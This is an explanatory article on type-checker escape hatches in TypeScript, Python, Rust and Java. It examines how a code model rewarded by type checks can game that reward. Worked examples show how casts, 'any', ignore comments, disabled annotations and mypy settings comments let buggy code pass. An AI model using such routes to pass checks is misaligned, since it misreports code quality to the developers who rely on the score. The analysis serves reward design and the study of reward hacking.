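# Type-system escape hatches as ways to game type-checker rewards

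## What does a passing type check prove, and why use it as a reward?

A type checker examines source code without running it and reports operations whose types do not fit. Programmers have long used type checkers to catch mistakes early. A checker can also assess any piece of code quickly and with no person involved, so developers of code-writing language models use its result as a score. They use the score to train models, to choose among a model's attempts, and to decide when a model may stop fixing its own code.

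Most type systems in everyday use have escape hatches, which are constructs or comments that make the checker accept code it would otherwise reject or could not verify. Examples include TypeScript's `any` type, Python's `Any` type and error-silencing comments, and Rust's `unsafe` keyword. Language designers included them on purpose, and people use them for good reasons. But a model that gets its score from the checker can use them too, and its score rises as it would if the code had passed without them.

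### Types and static checking

A type describes which operations make sense for a value. In TypeScript's *The Basics*, the opening chapter of the handbook for Microsoft's typed version of JavaScript, the idea comes down to which values a function can take and which will make it crash. Plain JavaScript settles that by running the code. A static checker predicts it beforehand, and it rejects this program:

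```ts
function nextAge(age: number) { return age + 1; }
const input = "23";
nextAge(input);
```

On the first line, the programmer uses the annotation `: number` to declare that `nextAge` takes a number. `input` has no annotation, but the checker infers from the quotation marks that it holds a string. The third line passes that string to `nextAge`, so the checker reports an error there. The mistake is real, because JavaScript's `+` also joins text, and the program would run without crashing and return "231".

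When TypeScript's compiler finds a type error, it reports the error but still outputs runnable JavaScript with the type annotations removed, unless an option is set to prevent this. TypeScript's guide for new programmers guarantees that code moved over from JavaScript will run as before, even if it has type errors. Any protection the types give comes before the program runs.

### What a pass proves

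The strongest guarantee a type check can give is soundness, which means that no program the checker accepts can commit the errors the type system exists to exclude. Milner (1978) proved in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* that well-typed programs in a small functional language cannot fail at run time because of a type error.

The slogan that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In Milner's mathematics, "wrong" is a particular value that signifies a runtime type error, as *Revisiting "well-typed programs cannot go wrong"* (2017) explains. A well-typed program can still return an incorrect answer. If `nextAge` subtracted 1 instead of adding it, its types would stay the same, and it would pass the type check even in a language with a sound type system.

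Milner also acknowledged that the checker rejects some useful programs. One of his examples is a function that applies a given operation to both members of a pair. Using it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words would work, but the checker rejects this because its rules give both members the same type. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a program has a bug, which is one legitimate reason for escape hatches to exist.

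Neither TypeScript nor Python is sound. TypeScript's design goals list a sound type system as a non-goal, in favour of balancing correctness and productivity. TypeScript's *Soundness* lists several places where the guarantee fails. In one, a programmer uses `any` to assert that the string "23" is a number, and nothing checks the assertion at runtime. With that assertion on its second line, the program above passes the type check and still returns "231".

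Both languages use gradual typing, which Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha introduced in 2006. It lets one program mix typed and untyped code, joined by a dynamic type that is compatible with every other type. In Python, this type is `Any`. According to *Type system concepts*, part of Python's official typing specification, `Any` stands for an unstated type, and a checker should report an error only if no type in its place would make the code correct. This compatibility is not transitive. A `tuple[int, int]` fits `tuple[Any, int]`, and `tuple[Any, int]` fits `tuple[str, int]`, but `tuple[int, int]` does not fit `tuple[str, int]`. A program that takes both steps can pass the check and still end up with an integer where it needs a string.

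The same specification describes a "gradual guarantee". If everything in a program has the type `Any`, the checker should report nothing, and removing annotations should never add errors. (Python treats this as a guideline, not a strict requirement.) The guarantee suits a team adding types to an old codebase one file at a time, but it is worrying as a scoring rule because removing type information can bring the error count to zero. The Python checker Pyre, according to its *Types in Python*, reports errors only in functions with an explicit parameter or return annotation, so a file without annotations passes.

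What a pass proves also depends on the checker's settings. TypeScript's handbook compares strictness to a dial, and with the option `strictNullChecks` off, the empty value `null` fits every type. In TypeScript or Python, a pass proves that the checker found no conflict among the types it had, at the chosen strictness. A pass doesn't prove in any language that the program does what the user asked for.

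*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how wide that last gap is. The researchers built a decoder that keeps a model from writing badly typed TypeScript by blocking any next piece of text from which no well-typed program could follow. They tested it on two standard sets of short programming problems with models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Type errors made up 94 percent of the models' compilation errors. When the models wrote new code or translated existing code, the decoder cut compilation errors by more than half, but the share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent in relative terms.

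### Three ways the verdict becomes a target

A checker reward is any score that developers compute from a type checker's or compiler's verdict and use to train a model, rank its samples or stop a repair loop.

Training here means reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, a function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring programs become more likely. Let E(y) be the number of errors that the checker reports for a program y. The simplest reward is

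r(y) = 1 if E(y) = 0, and r(y) = 0 otherwise.

Under this rule a program with one error scores no better than a program with fifty, so a model that never quite passes has nothing to learn from. A graded reward uses the count itself:

r(y) = −w · E(y),

where w is a positive weight that the trainer picks. For an agent that edits a project step by step, the natural score is the fall in the count at each step, w · (E before − E after).

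*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) bases such a stepwise reward on the diagnostics of Pyright, a Python type checker. The reward also includes terms for how safe an edit is and how confidently the agent has located the code it is about to change, and it subtracts a penalty for failed tool calls. In the paper's sample record, one step removes three errors at a weight of 0.5 each, which contributes 1.5 to a total reward of 1.924.

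If one adds up the error terms over a whole session without discounting later steps, everything cancels except the error counts at the start and end, so the total doesn't depend on how the errors went away. The agent gets the same 1.5 from these terms for repairing three errors as for silencing them with comments. Zhang intends the reward as shaping, an extra signal on top of a reward for finishing the task, and it follows a recipe that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. With the tool penalty at zero, a term of that form can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best overall. That no longer holds when a trainer makes the error count the whole reward, because the best behaviour is then whatever brings the count to zero.

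Ranking leaves the model unchanged. A developer samples several programs for the same prompt, runs the checker on each, and keeps those that pass or puts those with the fewest errors first. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) instead filters programs while the model is still writing them. It derives the filters from five samples on each of 100 TypeScript problems, and they block programs with errors that would prevent compilation. One filter also blocks functions that begin with a long run of spaces or blank lines, even though such functions can compile.

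The third use is the generate-check-repair loop. A model writes code, the checker reports errors, and the model uses the messages to try again until no errors remain or the attempts run out. Checking and repairing do not require a language model. The tool in *Using the TypeScript compiler to fix erroneous Node.js snippets* (2023) runs the compiler on a snippet, tries a series of hand-written fixes, and turns to TypeScript's built-in fixes if errors are left. It ignores one error, "Cannot find module", because installing the source package of every snippet in the NPM registry was impractical. That was sensible, but it shows that "no errors" always means no errors of the kinds somebody chose to count. When a language model does the repairs, the error message shows it which line is keeping the loop going, and a comment that suppresses the error ends the loop just as a repair would.

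### Why trainers like it

A type checker is appealing as a source of reward largely because it requires little besides the code. A reward based on tests requires tests, which someone has to write, and a machine for running untrusted programs. A reward based on similarity requires a correct solution to compare with.

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out these requirements side by side and trains two code models on several rewards. Its static check was Pylint, a linter that grades style and flags suspicious code, so the results apply to type checkers only by analogy. Dropping test execution cut the time per training attempt by only 9.4 percent, from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. The larger advantage of a static check is probably that it gives a more informative reward on hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails its tests. The test reward is then near zero and doesn't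 show which failures were closer to success, while a graded check still separates a poor attempt from a worse one. One model solved 67.1 percent of the HumanEval problems after training on the Pylint score and 53.9 percent after training on test results. For the other model, the difference was under two percentage points.

So it can be reasonable for trainers to use a static check as a reward. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend starting from the most faithful signal a task offers, which for runnable code means tests. A lot of real code has no adequate tests, and for that code the type checker may be the most faithful automatic signal available.

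### How the score and the quality come apart

When people write code in earnest, code that passes the type check is somewhat more likely to be good, so the check is informative. But far more programs pass than are good, and training reinforces any way of passing that the model already finds occasionally. Suppose a model attempts an awkward function twenty times. It writes the right type once, writes `any` five times, and fails the other fourteen times. A pass/fail reward gives all six passing attempts a score of 1, and five of those six teach the model to write `any`.

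Gaming here means raising the measured score without achieving the quality that the score stands for, whether or not the model plans to cheat or represents what it does as a shortcut.

Ouyang and colleagues include a very weak check in their comparison, a reward for code that merely parses. One model trained with this reward solved 7.3 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a harder set, compared with 14.9 percent when trained with the test reward. They take this as a sign that rewarding well-formed code encourages code that is valid but wrong. Their other model showed the opposite, solving 7.7 percent with the parsing reward and 3.6 percent with the test reward, so the result is suggestive at best.

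Masud and colleagues hope to make such rewards more trustworthy by basing them on deterministic tools, including static analysers and tests. This helps with the drifting standards of a learned judge but does little about escape hatches, because a checker that accepts `any` is working as designed. Their advice on combining signals is more useful here. They warn against weighted sums in which a good score on a substitute measure makes up for failed tests, and prefer to count the substitute only once the tests pass. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a reward of the form they warn against, R = α·R_func + β·R_sec, where R_func scores functional correctness and R_sec is based on the findings of Bandit, a security scanner for Python. Going by the formula alone, a program that fails its tests can still get credit for a clean scan. A type-error term in place of R_sec would have the same weakness.

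Another problem with counting errors is that not every error is a bug. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?* (2023) sorts the errors that occur when models annotate existing JavaScript packages. One type of error, for a property that does not exist on a type, includes cases where the code creates an empty object and adds its properties later. JavaScript allows this, but TypeScript requires the object's type to include those properties. Silencing such an error may not hide a bug, yet it earns the same reward as silencing one that does.

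### Three reasons for an escape hatch

An `any` in a model's output may be the right choice, one that a careful programmer would also make and a reviewer would accept. TypeScript's handbook says the checks sometimes get in the way, for example when someone is moving working JavaScript over to TypeScript. Pyre's manual likewise calls `Any` an escape hatch for adding types to a codebase over time.

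A model may also use `any` out of habit. Models learn to program from code that people wrote, which includes both justified and lazy uses of `any`, so a model will produce it at some rate before any reward training. This can still inflate a score, because a developer who keeps only the samples that pass the type checker also keeps those with a careless `any`. That is gaming under the definition above, even though no checker reward taught the model to do it.

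Another possibility is that the reward strengthened the behaviour. Showing this requires comparing the same model before and after training on a type-checker reward, or two copies that differ only in the reward. Either comparison must use the same tasks and some measure of whether the types got worse. Even a high count of escape hatches in finished code is not enough to show that the reward had this effect.

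## Which constructs make a type checker accept badly typed code?

Escape hatches differ in how much checking they switch off, from one expression to a whole project. They are easiest to compare on a single bug. The function below should turn the text in a form field into a number, but the programmer has forgotten the conversion:

```ts
function readAge(text: string): number {
  return text;
}
```

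TypeScript rejects this, because text does not fit the return type `number`. The Python version has the same bug:

```python
def read_age(text: str) -> int:
    return text
```

mypy, a widely used Python type checker, rejects it with an error that carries the code `return-value`.

The correct fix is to return `Number(text)` in TypeScript or `int(text)` in Python. An escape hatch makes the type checker accept the function but leaves the bug in place. In TypeScript, `readAge("23")` then returns the string "23", and `readAge("23") + 1` gives "231". In Python, `read_age("23")` also returns "23". Adding 1 to it raises a `TypeError`, but `read_age("23") * 2` runs and gives "2323".

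### TypeScript's `any` and `unknown`

The `any` type switches off checking for a value. According to TypeScript's *Everyday Types*, a program can read any property of such a value, call it like a function, or assign it to a variable of any type, and the compiler reports nothing. One `any` is enough to get `readAge` accepted, and it can go in any of three places:

```ts
function readAge1(text: any): number { return text; }
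function readAge2(text: string): any { return text; }
function readAge3(text: string): number { return text as any; }
```

All three functions return the string "23" when given "23", so adding 1 gives "231". `readAge2` hides the least because it no longer declares that it returns a number. The other two still declare a number return type, and the compiler relies on it at every call.

An `any` also spreads, because whatever a program computes from an `any` value usually has the type `any` too:

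```ts
const text: any = "23";
const person = { age: text };   // person.age is any
const next = person.age + 1;    // next is any, and holds "231"
const age: number = next;       // accepted
age.toFixed();                  // accepted, but crashes at runtime
```

The programmer wrote `any` once, and it spread to two more expressions. The annotation `: number` on the fourth line stops the spread but arguably makes things worse, because the compiler then treats a string as a number and nothing about `age` shows that an `any` was involved.

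A value can also have type `any` without anyone writing `any`. When a parameter has no annotation and the compiler can't infer its type, the compiler typically gives it type `any`, unless the option `noImplicitAny` makes that an error. Library functions can return `any` too, and `JSON.parse`, JavaScript's standard function for reading JSON data, is a common source.

TypeScript's `unknown` type is a safer alternative to `any`. Both accept every value, but a program can do almost nothing with an `unknown` value until it has checked what the value is. A ZetCode tutorial calls a method that doesn't exist on a value of each type. The call on the `any` value compiles and fails at runtime with "a.foo is not a function", while the compiler rejects the call on the `unknown` value.

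If `readAge` takes an `unknown` parameter, `return text` is still an error. The function has to test the value first:

```ts
function readAge(value: unknown): number {
  if (typeof value === "number") return value;
  return Number(value);
}
```

Inside the `if`, the compiler knows that `value` is a number. This version gives 24 for `readAge("23") + 1`.

A carelessly written function can still pass the type checker if it declares its return type as `unknown`. A `readAge` function declared this way may return anything, but the compiler then reports an error in the caller if it tries to compute `readAge("23") + 1`. With `any`, the compiler reports no error in either place.

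### Assertions in TypeScript

A type assertion, written `value as T`, makes the compiler treat a value as type `T` instead of the type it would otherwise assign. In an example from TypeScript's handbook, the programmer knows that a certain element on a web page is a drawing canvas, but the lookup's declared type is only a general page element, so the programmer adds `as HTMLCanvasElement`. The compiler removes assertions from the JavaScript it outputs, so every assertion in TypeScript is a cast that is not checked at runtime.

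There is one restriction. An assertion may only make a type more specific or less specific, so the compiler rejects `text as number`. Two assertions in a row get past this:

```ts
function readAge(text: string): number {
  return text as unknown as number;   // accepted; adding 1 gives "231"
}
```

The first assertion makes the type less specific and the second makes it more specific, so each is legal by itself. The error message for the single assertion contains a warning that the conversion may be a mistake, along with an instruction to "convert the expression to 'unknown' first" if it was intentional. A model in a generate-check-repair loop may follow that instruction without first considering, as a person can, whether the conversion was intentional.

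A single type assertion is often enough to make the compiler accept badly typed code. The expression `{} as { age: number }` asserts that an empty object has a numeric `age`. The compiler accepts this because the second type is a more specific version of the first. Reading `age` gives `undefined`, JavaScript's value for something absent, and adding 1 to that gives `NaN` ("not a number").

The non-null assertion, a `!` after an expression, covers only absent values. It asserts that a value is neither `null` nor `undefined`. It cannot rescue `readAge`, whose bug is text in place of a number, but it can hide a failed lookup:

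```ts
function findAge(ages: Map<string, number>, name: string): number {
  return ages.get(name)!;
}
```

`get` returns `undefined` for a name that isn't in the map, so in strict mode the compiler rejects the function if the `!` is left out. Adding the `!` makes the function pass, and a missing name again leads to `NaN` once the program does arithmetic with the result.

### Suppression comments in TypeScript

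Suppression comments leave the types alone and hide the error message. The comment `// @ts-ignore` hides every error on the next line:

```ts
function readAge(text: string): number {
  // @ts-ignore
  return text;   // accepted; adding 1 gives "231"
}
```

Josh Goldberg, who later contributed an alternative directive to TypeScript, describes `@ts-ignore` as a last resort for the rare cases where the compiler's error is wrong. `@ts-ignore` has no effect on a line without errors, so it can stay in the code after the original error is gone and hide a new one on the same line.

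Goldberg's alternative is `// @ts-expect-error`, which makes `readAge` pass in the same way, with the same "231". But if the next line has no error, the compiler reports the comment as unused, as Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) explains. Someone who later fixes the line therefore has to delete the comment too. The comment suppresses any error on that line, though, so the compiler won't report it as unused if a different error replaces the original one.

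Microsoft recommends `@ts-expect-error` for tests that deliberately misuse a function and for quick workarounds that a team expects to remove soon. It recommends `@ts-ignore` for large projects where new errors have no clear owner, for upgrades where a line fails under one compiler version but not the other, and for developers who don't have time to decide between the two comments.

A `// @ts-nocheck` comment at the top of a file suppresses all type errors in that file. `readAge` then passes the type checker unchanged and still produces "231".

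### The Python routes

Under mypy's default settings, each of these versions of `read_age` passes:

```python
from typing import Any, cast, no_type_check

def read_age1(text: Any) -> int: return text
def read_age2(text: str) -> Any: return text
def read_age3(text: str) -> int: return cast(int, text)
def read_age4(text: str) -> int: return text  # type: ignore
def read_age5(text): return text

@no_type_check
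def read_age6(text: str) -> int: return text
```

All six return "23" for "23", and adding 1 raises a `TypeError`.

Python's `Any` behaves much like TypeScript's `any`. According to mypy's *Dynamically typed code*, calling an `Any` value or reading one of its attributes usually gives another `Any`. Code can also contain `Any` values without anyone writing `Any`. Mypy treats a parameter annotated as a plain `list` as a list of `Any`, and it gives the type `Any` to values from third-party libraries for which it has no type information.

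The closest Python equivalent of `unknown` is `object`, which accepts every value but allows only operations that work on every value. mypy's manual advises programmers who are unsure to use `object` and switch to `Any` only if the checker reports an error. This is reasonable advice for someone who will think about the error, but a model scored by the checker would follow it by using `Any` wherever the code would otherwise lose points.

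`cast(int, text)` is an unchecked cast. At runtime, `cast` returns its second argument unchanged. mypy doesn't require the two types to be related, so Python doesn't need an equivalent of TypeScript's double assertion.

The comment `# type: ignore` hides all of mypy's errors on its line. Adding an error code, as in `# type: ignore[return-value]`, limits it to one kind of error. That comment would hide the error in `read_age4`, but `# type: ignore[attr-defined]`, which covers missing attributes, would not. As mypy's *Error codes* points out, naming the code avoids accidentally hiding other, possibly more serious errors. Some codes cover others, though. An ignore comment for `assignment`, for example, also hides errors about assigning to a method.

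The `no_type_check` decorator, written on the line above a definition, makes mypy skip a whole function or class and treat it as if it had no annotations. mypy's *Type inference and type annotations* gives the example of a function that is annotated as returning text but returns the number 12345 without an error. Anyone reading a decorated function such as `read_age6` still sees its annotations, which may be worse than seeing none.

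`read_age5` passes without any special construct because it has no annotations. Like Pyre, mypy by default doesn't check the body of a function without annotations, so even `2 + 'a'` passes silently there, according to mypy's documentation.

In an example from Code Maven's course slides, a function whose signature has no annotations assigns the number 42 to a variable annotated as text. mypy prints a note that it did not check the function's body, then "Success: no issues found in 1 source file". A scoring script that counts errors gives this file full marks, because the note is not an error. With the option `--check-untyped-defs`, mypy finds the mistake.

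mypy's `--strict` option turns on a bundle of further checks, and these close some of the routes. It rejects `read_age5` for its missing annotations. It also rejects `read_age1`, because the bundle includes a check for functions that return an `Any` value after declaring something more definite. `read_age2` still passes because it declares `Any` openly, and so do the cast and the ignore comment. The mypy documentation states this limit itself: strict mode catches type errors as long as the programmer hasn't used intentional methods such as ignore comments or casts. Deliberate use is what matters when a model is working for a score, so strict mode alone won't prevent gaming.

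### Configuration switches

Settings affect the most code. In TypeScript, the `strict` option controls a group of checks. Turning it off does not make `readAge` pass as written, because text in place of a number is an error at every level of strictness, but it does allow other workarounds. If the programmer deletes the parameter's annotation, leaving `function readAge(text): number`, strict mode rejects the missing type. Without strict mode, `text` silently becomes `any`, and the function passes the type checker and returns "23". With `strict` off, the lookup function `findAge` also passes without its `!`.

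The default recently changed. The TypeScript team proposed turning on `strict` in version 6.0 unless a project explicitly disables it, and the security company Socket lists this among the changes in the finished release. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) confirms that this version, released in July 2026, keeps the new defaults. So the same code can pass under TypeScript 5.9 and fail under 6.0 when neither run specifies `strict`. Anyone comparing pass rates between studies needs to know both the version and the settings.

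mypy's configuration file can silence all errors in one package or disable a single error code everywhere. Disabling `return-value` would get the original `read_age` accepted, along with every other function that returns the wrong type, and the result at runtime would be the same `TypeError`. Another option, `--no-strict-optional`, is the counterpart to switching off TypeScript's `strictNullChecks`. A function that declares a text result can then return Python's empty value, `None`, without an error. mypy's documentation calls this option "evil" and warns against using it without understanding it.

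Even if a trainer keeps the configuration file out of a model's reach, the model can still change mypy's settings through comments in the code. `# mypy: ignore-errors` at the top of a file hides all errors in that file, and `# mypy: disable-error-code="return-value"` hides one kind. According to mypy's documentation on error codes, these comments adjust whatever the configuration file has set.

### What Rust's `unsafe` permits

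Rust is a language for low-level software such as operating systems. Its compiler checks much more than TypeScript's or mypy does, enforcing rules about memory as well as types. For instance, a part of the compiler called the borrow checker makes sure that no reference outlives the data it points to. The keyword `unsafe` exists for correct programs that break these rules or do things the compiler can't verify.

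Rust's *Unsafety*, a page of the language reference, lists the operations that need it:

- reading or writing through a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address
- reading or writing a global variable that can change or that other code defines
- reading a field of a union, a type whose fields share the same memory
- calling a function marked `unsafe`, including functions from other languages such as C
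- implementing an `unsafe` trait, which is an interface whose rules the compiler can't check
- declaring a block of external functions, since the 2024 edition of the language
- applying an `unsafe` attribute, such as one that controls a function's name in the finished program

A newer copy of the list, in Rustmax's *Unsafety*, adds one more item, calls to functions that rely on special processor features the calling code hasn't enabled.

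Everything else stays under the usual checks. People often say that `unsafe` turns off the borrow checker, and this is wrong. Klabnik (2018), in *You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust*, starts with a program that takes a read-only reference to a variable and then, while that reference is still in use, a second reference that can change the variable. The compiler rejects it. He then puts the same lines inside an `unsafe` block, and the compiler rejects them again. Ordinary type errors survive as well:

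```rust
fn read_age1(text: &str) -> i32 { text }             // rejected
fn read_age2(text: &str) -> i32 { unsafe { text } }  // rejected
fn read_age3(text: &str) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *(text.as_ptr() as *const i32) }        // accepted
}
```

The second function shows that `unsafe` doesn't make the compiler accept a plain mismatch between text and a number. The third function takes the address of the text, casts it to the address of a 32-bit integer, and reads from it. Of these steps, only the read needs `unsafe`. Rust has rules about what a normal reference points to and for how long, but these don't apply to raw pointers, so the compiler relies on the type the programmer gave the pointer.

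Here the label is false. The text "23" occupies two bytes, but the function reads four. In Rust this is undefined behaviour, so the language sets no limits on what the program does next. It might return a meaningless number, crash, or appear to work until someone compiles it with other settings.

The compiler checks even less when code uses the standard function `transmute`, which reinterprets a value's bits as another type. The compiler checks only that the two types have the same size. Transmuting the 32-bit integer 23 into a 32-bit floating-point number compiles and yields about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is useless but well defined. Transmuting the byte 23 into a Boolean is undefined behaviour because, according to an older edition of the official Rust book, a Boolean can only be 0 or 1.

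`unsafe` therefore permits less than `any`, but mistakes with it can be more serious. The bug in `readAge` produces "231" every time, so a test would catch it, but a test of the third Rust function might pass on one machine and fail on another.

### Java's delayed failure

Java checks most casts at runtime, so a wrong cast usually fails on the line where it stands. Casts between generic types, such as a list of text and a list of numbers, are an exception:

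```java
static List<Integer> readAges(List<String> texts) {
    return (List<Integer>) (Object) texts;    // warning only
}

List<Integer> ages = readAges(List.of("23")); // no failure yet
int first = ages.get(0);                      // ClassCastException
```

Java's compiler rejects a direct cast between two list types but accepts one that goes through `Object`, much as TypeScript accepts one through `unknown`. It warns that the cast is unchecked. Lists don't keep their element type at run time, so the cast succeeds. If the cast was to a list of numbers, the program fails only when it takes out an element and tries to use it as a number. In a large program, that may happen in another file written by someone else, and the error report will point there.

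Java's unchecked warning has no effect on a reward based only on whether the code compiles. Even if the reward counts warnings, a model can hide this one by adding the annotation `@SuppressWarnings("unchecked")`.

### When an escape hatch is the right choice

An assertion can be true even when the checker can't confirm it. The canvas on the web page is one example. A book on Exploring JS, a site that hosts JavaScript and TypeScript books, gives a harder one: a function that takes an object and adds a dollar sign before each property name. TypeScript can describe the result type exactly but can't verify that the function's code produces it. The book asserts the result with `as any`, which it calls an extreme measure that is unavoidable here. A test confirms that the function returns the type it declares, whereas the assertion made with `as any` in `readAge` is false.

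Sometimes the error comes from someone else's code. In the mypy manual's example, a web framework now accepts a port number where it used to accept only text, but its developers haven't updated their annotations. The call `app.run(8000)` works, but mypy rejects it. An ignore comment is the right response until the annotations are updated, and the manual recommends adding a short note explaining why it is there.

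The usual defence of `any` is that it allows gradual migration. O'Reilly's *Unsoundness and the any Type*, a chapter of *Effective TypeScript*, accepts that defence but also calls the type "prone to abuse". A post on oida.dev defends `any` more strongly, arguing that every value in plain JavaScript is in effect already an `any`.

Counting these constructs usually doesn't reveal why they were used. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) classes type assertions and non-null assertions as "anti-patterns" because they can lead to runtime errors by bypassing the compiler's checks. This describes the risk fairly, but it puts the canvas assertion and the double assertion in `readAge` in the same class, and someone has to read the surrounding code to tell them apart.

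These constructs are hard to find reliably with a text search. Searching TypeScript code for `as` also matches `as const`, which makes types more precise, and misses assertions written in the older angle-bracket syntax. Searching for the `!` of a non-null assertion also matches JavaScript's "not" operator. A missing annotation leaves no text to search for, so finding it takes a tool that analyses the program's structure or types.

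| Construct | Scope | Does a text search find it? | Legitimate uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript `any`, Python `Any` | Expression or declaration, then whatever derives from it | Only where someone wrote the word | Gradual migration; code too dynamic for the checker |
| TypeScript `as`, `as unknown as` | Expression | Mostly, with false hits such as `as const` | A type the programmer knows and the compiler can't infer |
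| TypeScript `!` | Expression | Poorly | A value that earlier code guarantees is present |
| `@ts-ignore` | Next line | Yes | Wrong compiler errors; version upgrades |
| `@ts-expect-error` | Next line | Yes | Tests of deliberate misuse; short-lived workarounds |
| `@ts-nocheck` | File | Yes | Generated files; files awaiting migration |
| Python `cast` | Expression | Yes | A type the programmer knows and the checker can't infer |
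| `# type: ignore` | Line | Yes | Outdated library annotations |
| `@no_type_check` | Function or class | Yes | Code that uses annotations for something other than types |
| `# mypy: ignore-errors` | File | Yes | Test files; files awaiting migration |
| Unannotated Python function | Function | No | Old code that nobody has typed yet |
| Looser checker settings | Package or project | Only in configuration files, commands or settings comments | Gradual adoption of stricter checks |
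| Rust `unsafe` | Block, function, trait or declaration | Yes, except inside libraries | Hardware access; calls to C; low-level data structures |
| Java unchecked generic cast | Expression | No, but the compiler warns | Generic containers whose contents the programmer controls |

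## Can badly typed code pass when it contains no escape hatch?

TypeScript and Python both accept some badly typed code that uses no escape hatch at all. Here is the age bug again, in a form that passes TypeScript's strict mode:

```ts
function readAge(text: string): number {
  return JSON.parse(JSON.stringify(text));
}
```

`JSON.stringify` turns a value into JSON text and `JSON.parse` turns it back, so `readAge("23")` returns the string "23", and adding 1 gives "231". JavaScript programmers often copy objects this way, so a reviewer might not question it. Python's `json.loads(json.dumps(text))` does the same, and it passes even mypy's `--strict` mode if the function stores the result in a variable annotated as `int` before returning it.

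This function passes because `JSON.parse` returns `any`, even though `any` doesn't appear in the function's code. Other gaps come from rules that don't involve `any`, which TypeScript's designers deliberately made loose so that the compiler would accept the JavaScript people already write.

### Why consistency cannot be transitive

An ordinary type checker compares the type of an argument with the type of the parameter and wants them to match. Gradual typing needs a looser test, because part of a type may be unknown. Siek and Taha (2006), in *Gradual Typing for Functional Languages*, call this test consistency. They write the unknown type as `?` and "σ is consistent with τ" as σ ~ τ, and they define the relation with four rules:

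- τ ~ τ
- τ ~ ?
- ? ~ τ
- (σ₁ → σ₂) ~ (τ₁ → τ₂), if σ₁ ~ τ₁ and σ₂ ~ τ₂

The last rule compares two function types by their parameters and results. Together, the rules make two types consistent when their known parts agree. For example, the checker rejects a call that passes a Boolean to a function parameter annotated `number`, but it accepts the same call if the programmer deletes the annotation, because the parameter's type becomes `?`.

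Consistency works in both directions but, as the earlier tuple example showed, it isn't transitive. Suppose it were:

1. `number` ~ `?`, by the second rule.
2. `?` ~ `string`, by the third rule.
3. So `number` ~ `string`.

The same three steps work for any two types, so every type would be consistent with every other, and the checker could never reject anything.

An earlier design by Thatte, called quasi-static typing, had a version of this problem. It treated the dynamic type as a supertype of every type and also allowed implicit conversions from it back to other types. A Boolean could be converted to the dynamic type and then to `number`, so the checker accepted a Boolean where the programmer had asked for a number. Thatte added a second pass to catch conversions that could never succeed, but Siek and Taha found a way around that pass too.

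Python's typing specification defines the relation differently, in a way that makes it easier to see why transitivity fails. Two types are consistent if replacing each `Any` in them with some type can make them the same. Step 1 above is allowed because `Any` can be replaced with `number`, and step 2 because it can be replaced with `string`, but no single replacement works for both.

In the JSON example, the two steps happen in different places. `JSON.parse` is declared to return `any`, which discards the fact that the value is a string, and `readAge` then accepts that `any` as a number.

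*Understanding TypeScript* (Bierman, Abadi and Torgersen, 2014) locates this step in a mathematical model of the language. It first defines a safe core, in which a value of any type can go into an `any` variable but an `any` value can't go into a variable of another type. It proves that running a program in this core never produces a value that conflicts with its type. It then adds the rules of real TypeScript that the core leaves out. One lets an `any` value go into a variable of any other type, which the paper calls "quite drastic" because assignment stops being transitive. The others allow unchecked assertions, unchecked indexing, and some unsafe replacements of one object or function type by another.

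### What deleting annotations does to the score

The gradual guarantee, which Python treats as a guideline, began as a theorem. Siek, Vitousek and colleagues (2015), in *Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing*, proved it for a small language. Take two programs, e and e′, that are identical except that e′ has less precise annotations. The theorem has three parts:

- If e passes the type check, so does e′.
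- If e runs and produces a value, e′ produces an equivalent value.
- If e′ produces a value, e either produces an equivalent value or stops with an error at a run-time type check.

The first part implies that r(e′) ≥ r(e) for a pass/fail reward r, because e′ passes whenever e does. In a language with this guarantee, making types less precise never lowers a model's reward. Sometimes it raises the reward, as it did when `read_age` lost its annotations and passed mypy's default check.

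TypeScript's strict mode breaks the guarantee by rejecting parameters whose types it can't infer. This is useful in a reward because deleting an annotation can then lower the score, though it is inconvenient for a team halfway through a migration.

### Erasure and run-time checks

In Siek and Taha's design, when the type checker accepts a doubtful value because its type is consistent with the expected one, the compiler inserts a run-time check on the value. They proved that if a program in their language finishes, it produces either a value of the expected type or an error from one of these checks.

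Siek and colleagues illustrate this with an unannotated function that passes text to an annotated greatest-common-divisor function. The inserted check stops the program just before the call, so the text never reaches code annotated as taking integers.

TypeScript keeps the permissive checker, but its compiler removes the types, so nothing checks them at run time. Bierman and colleagues call this full erasure. Python keeps annotations that a program can read, but it doesn't enforce them. A wrong value can therefore pass through much of a program before it causes an error, like the string in the earlier `any` example, which caused no crash until the program called `toFixed`. The error message then mentions `toFixed` but not where the wrong type came in.

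Gierczak, Menon and colleagues (2024) write in *Gradually Typed Languages Should Be Vigilant!* that industrial languages tend to ignore types after static checking, while academic ones turn them into various run-time checks. Typed Racket, a typed version of Racket, uses contracts, which check that a value fits its declared type when it passes from untyped code to typed code.

Functions make this harder, because no algorithm can work out what every function will return. The contract wraps the function in a proxy, a stand-in object that checks every call. In an example from Siek and colleagues, a typed function for computing derivatives receives an untyped function that returns nothing for negative inputs. The first call works, but the second fails deep inside the typed code. The error can still point back to where the untyped function came in.

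Transient checking uses quick, shallow checks instead of proxies. Whenever typed code receives a value, it checks the value's basic type, for example that it is a list. It doesn't check the elements until the program takes them out, so it catches fewer mistakes at the boundary.

These checks cost time and compatibility:

- Contracts can be very slow. In the worst cases that researchers measured in the 2010s, mixing typed and untyped modules made Typed Racket programs run more than a hundred times slower.
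- Transient checks are cheaper to start with. For Reticulated Python, a research variant of Python, researchers eliminated the measured overhead by using type inference together with PyPy, a faster implementation of the language.
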